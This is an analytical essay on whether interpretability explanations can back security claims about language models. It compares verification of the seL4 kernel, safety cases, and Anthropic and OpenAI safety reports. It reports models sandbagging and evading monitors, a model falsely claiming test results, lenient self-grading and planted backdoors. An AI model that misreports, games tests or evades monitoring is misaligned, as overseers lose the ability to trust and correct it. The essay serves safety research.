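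To show that a model has no mechanism for deception, researchers have to account for every place where one could be. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that has examined 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no deception circuit, though the circuit may be in the other 70%. Starting with the most suspicious parts may not be enough. A team could study the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour and find that none of them causes deception, even though features with innocent descriptions do.

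Finding no faults in a model is some evidence that it has none, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the search would find a fault that exists. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and their method never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 80% of hidden goals, a search that finds nothing reduces the chance to about 2%. If it finds only 20% of them, the chance is still about 8%. Researchers can estimate the success rate by planting goals in models and searching for them, but faults that nobody planted seem harder to find, so the estimate will probably be too high.

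### Saying exactly what the model won't do

A security claim has to specify the forbidden behaviour and the inputs it covers. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a given output violates the claim. For example, the claim "The model never deceives its users" leaves open whether the model may write a villain's lies in a novel, or say something true but misleading.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how Anthropic tried to define misalignment in its August 2026 risk report. Under this definition, a computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person "with full understanding of the situation" would object to it, for instance as unethical or illegal. This sensibly includes scheming that never shows in the output. But nobody yet has the full understanding that the definition requires, so no program could check a model against it.

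A narrower claim is easier to check. For example, a developer could claim that an agent will never delete a backup without a valid approval code, whatever text it reads. A program could recognise every violation. The claim must cover any text because an agent reads web pages and files that an attacker may have written, as well as its user's instructions.

However, a narrow claim covers only what it names. Anthropic's report analyses eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. Mowshowitz considers the list useful but objects that ruling out eight known dangers doesn't rule out the others.

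### What the last 1% could contain

An explanation also has to cover the whole model, or at least limit what the unexplained remainder can do. A high percentage is not enough. At one bit per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters holds a trillion bits. If researchers explained 99% of it, they would leave ten billion bits, or about 1.25 gigabytes. A rule of 500 words takes some 5,000 bits at ten bits a word, so the remainder has room for

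10,000,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 2 million such rules.

Researchers would have to explain more than 99.9999995% of the model to leave too little room for even one 500-word harmful rule. A harmful rule could be much shorter, because it can use abilities that researchers have already explained and consider harmless. If a model can write and send emails, a rule that makes it send a confidential file to the wrong person needs to specify little more than when to do so.

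This calculation shows only what could fit in the remainder. Most of it would presumably be obscure facts and noise, but the figure could be 99% whether or not the remainder also contained a dangerous instruction.

A limit on the unexplained part's effect would be more useful than a limit on its size. Suppose researchers could prove that the explained part of a model always scores refusing a certain kind of request at least 3 points above complying, and that the unexplained part can never change this difference by more than 2 points. The whole model would then always score refusing such requests above complying, however large the unexplained part was. Current methods for large models mostly measure the unexplained part's average effect on ordinary text, which is weak evidence about its largest possible effect.

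Researchers may also overestimate how much they have explained. Barez and colleagues note that this happened twice with the small networks that combine elements of a mathematical group.

### Hostile inputs and accumulating errors

To support a security claim, an explanation has to be faithful on hostile inputs as well as typical ones. Researchers usually test explanations on ordinary text, but attackers look for inputs on which an explanation fails. A steering vector that reduces toxic language on a standard test may not work on new slang or other languages, and Barez and colleagues point out that it would fail without warning. Attackers may also learn which features a monitor relies on and then write requests that don't activate them. Barez and colleagues therefore suggest testing safeguards against adversaries who know exactly how the safeguards work.

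Errors must also stay within known limits when researchers combine explanations of different parts. If a model has 100 layers and the explanation of each layer is right on 99.9% of inputs, all 100 explanations are right on only about 90% of inputs, assuming the errors are unrelated. But the errors may be related, and an attacker can search for inputs on which they reinforce each other. Researchers can avoid this problem by assuming the worst case, but this leads to structureless error, which is why the guarantees of compact proofs are so loose.

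### Outside checks, updates and disguise

People who don't trust the author of an explanation need to be able to check it. A developer that wants to release a model has an interest in a reassuring result, and AI systems that do the checking may be biased as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1, when grading transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, was slightly more lenient if told that Claude had produced them. The difference was only 0.1 points out of 10, but a more capable model trying to protect its copies could be much more lenient. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a critical review of an earlier card, raises a related concern about AI judges that closely resemble the model they assess.

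Outside reviewers can reduce the problem. For one report on sabotage, Anthropic gave unpublished evidence to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR agreed with the company's assessment of the risk level but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. This is much better than no review, though members of the public have to trust METR about evidence they can't see.

An explanation also has to remain valid after the developer updates the model, which often happens. Further training can change a circuit or create a new one. For example, a team might report that it had removed the circuit behind some deceptive behaviour, and a backup pathway might then emerge. Barez and colleagues therefore want regulators to re-examine earlier analyses whenever a developer fine-tunes the model.

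Finally, the explanation has to be sound even if someone deliberately made the model look harmless, or if training did so unintentionally. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection can detect certain planted behaviours. A security claim must therefore also specify who could have interfered with the training.

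### A proof about 7,500 lines of code

The seL4 kernel is one of the best examples of software that meets nearly all of these requirements. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and hardware. seL4 is a microkernel, which means that its designers kept this core as small as possible. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, gives its size as 8,700 lines of C plus a few hundred lines of assembly code.

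The researchers proved that 7,500 lines of the kernel's C code do exactly what a formal specification requires. If the assumptions of the proof hold, the kernel never crashes and never performs an unsafe operation, whatever the programs running on it do. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of code. People wrote it by hand and a computer checked it. By 2015, after the researchers had added features and proved more properties, the proof files had grown to around 500,000 lines.

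seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users still have to take on trust. The proof doesn't cover the assembly code or the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It assumes that the hardware works, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. A separate proof that secrets don't leak ignores timing, so an attacker might still learn something from how long an operation takes. For one aspect of memory, the developers admit that the computer can't check whether they have listed every necessary condition.

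Users know where these gaps are and can examine them separately. They also don't have to trust the people who wrote the proof, because a program with a deliberately small core checks it, and a separate tool can check the result again. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead.

A language model is much larger than seL4. At five words per line of code and ten bits per word, seL4's verified code comes to about 375,000 bits. The unexplained 1% of a trillion-parameter model would be around 27,000 times as large. But the lack of a specification may be an even bigger obstacle. Nobody can write down what a chatbot should say in every conversation the way seL4's developers could write down what every function should do. A proof about a language model could therefore establish only narrower properties, such as compliance with the rule about deleting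 backups.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Most dangerous machines are used without a proof that they are safe. In industries such as nuclear power and rail, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. They divide the main claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence, including tests, calculations and operating records. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

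Partial understanding is useful in a safety case because it can support one of the smaller claims without supporting the whole argument. For example, if a developer relies on a test of honesty, researchers might use the model's activations to check whether it recognised that it was being tested. Engineers can also add independent safeguards in case a claim turns out to be wrong.

But the people who write a safety case can end up just confirming what they already believe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger. Its writers had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for over 30 years. AI developers also rely heavily on the track records of earlier models, which are much shorter than the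 Nimrod's.

### What the laboratories claim

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to safety cases for language models. The August report, as Mowshowitz summarises it, makes eight claims and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. The first claim, which several of the others depend on, is that current models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The main evidence for it is that models do badly when tested on hiding their reasoning or actions.

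The report also argues that monitoring would probably catch dangerous behaviour. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic unintentionally gave models internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and didn't notice until it reviewed old records. In three cases the models had hacked real websites. This weakens any argument that starts from nobody having noticed a problem, though it doesn't show that the monitoring would miss a catastrophe.

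Evidence from a model's internals has a modest role in arguments for security claims. In its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of at least six supports for the claim that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. The others include exercises with deliberately misaligned models and the model's unreliability on complex tasks.

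The September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes such an investigation in more detail. The two models share weights but have different safeguards. An AI investigator based on Claude read transcripts with the help of a natural language autoencoder, looking for places where the model's activations seemed to differ from what the model wrote.

In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model represented that it had "never actually" run the simulation and was making up the result. In another transcript, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, but the descriptions referred to the conversation as a graded exercise, even though nobody had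 mentioned grading. The investigator also found cases where the model seemed to have decided on a harmful action before it began reasoning about whether to take it.

Anthropic concludes that none of these findings indicates a significant misalignment concern. The findings are useful for showing that certain problems exist, but they are weak evidence that there are no worse ones. The investigator mostly saw transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so it was likely to miss problems that don't show in behaviour. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, not the released version. Claude also did most of the reading, although people reviewed the results. The card's update to the argument about catastrophic risk reasonably omits these findings.

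Anthropic has used sparse autoencoders in a similar way. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a system that flagged training transcripts in which certain features were unusually active. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active when the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. This method also provides leads, but only for behaviour for which the dictionary has a suitable feature.

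Anthropic's safeguards against hacking use internal evidence more directly. A probe reads Fable 5.1's activations on all traffic and passes anything that seems related to cybersecurity to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic can use the probe without understanding how Fable works, because it can measure how often the probe fails by attacking it. The company says that getting around these safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible", which is a sensible statement but not a security claim in the strict sense.

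OpenAI relies more on behaviour and written reasoning, judging by the safety overview that opens its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the models' written reasoning. It later added to the card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

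In the overview, OpenAI says it has seen no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. From this, it infers that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical commentary on the card, says the claims about Astra's inability to hide messages are unjustified.

### How the explanations measure up

The table grades five kinds of explanation as of December 2026. Each grade applies only to the networks on which researchers have tried the method, and for compact proofs these networks are tiny.

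| Requirement | Circuits in sparse models | Feature dictionaries | AI-written descriptions | Compact proofs | Heuristic explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise claim about behaviour and inputs | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on what the remainder can do | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Faithful on hostile inputs | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Error limits survive combination | No | No | No | Yes, but loosely | Partly |
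| Distrustful outsiders can check it | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Valid after an update | No | No | No | Yes, after a new calculation | Planned |
| Sound if the model looks falsely harmless | No | No | No | Yes | Planned |

Compact proofs do best by a wide margin. The argument behind a compact proof holds for any weights in a network of the same design, so after an update someone only has to rerun the program. If training had shaped the network to look harmless, the proof would give a weaker guarantee but not a false one. The "partly" is there because a guarantee of 95% accuracy may leave an attacker 5% of the inputs to choose from.

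Heuristic explanations also concern precisely defined quantities, and ARC designed them with deceptive models in mind. But their estimates depend on the assumption that undiscovered structure makes no difference, so they don't limit what the unexplained part of the network can do. They also average over many inputs, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. ARC has not yet tested them on a model that could deceive anyone, and outsiders would have to trust whoever produced the explanation.

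Circuits in sparse models are rated "partly" for precision because their tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, are well defined. Anyone with a model's weights can repeat the experiments behind a circuit or a dictionary, but outsiders don't have the weights of Claude or GPT-6 Astra. Parameter decomposition would get much the same grades as dictionaries. Its training includes an adversarial search, but for harmful combinations of parts rather than hostile inputs.

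Laboratories could make their internal evidence much stronger with the tools they already have. They could examine the released version of a model instead of an early snapshot, and include randomly chosen transcripts alongside the flagged ones. An outside group could plant hidden behaviours in copies of the model, and the laboratory could publish how many its investigators found. Readers would then know how much weight to give the result when the same investigators find nothing in the original model.
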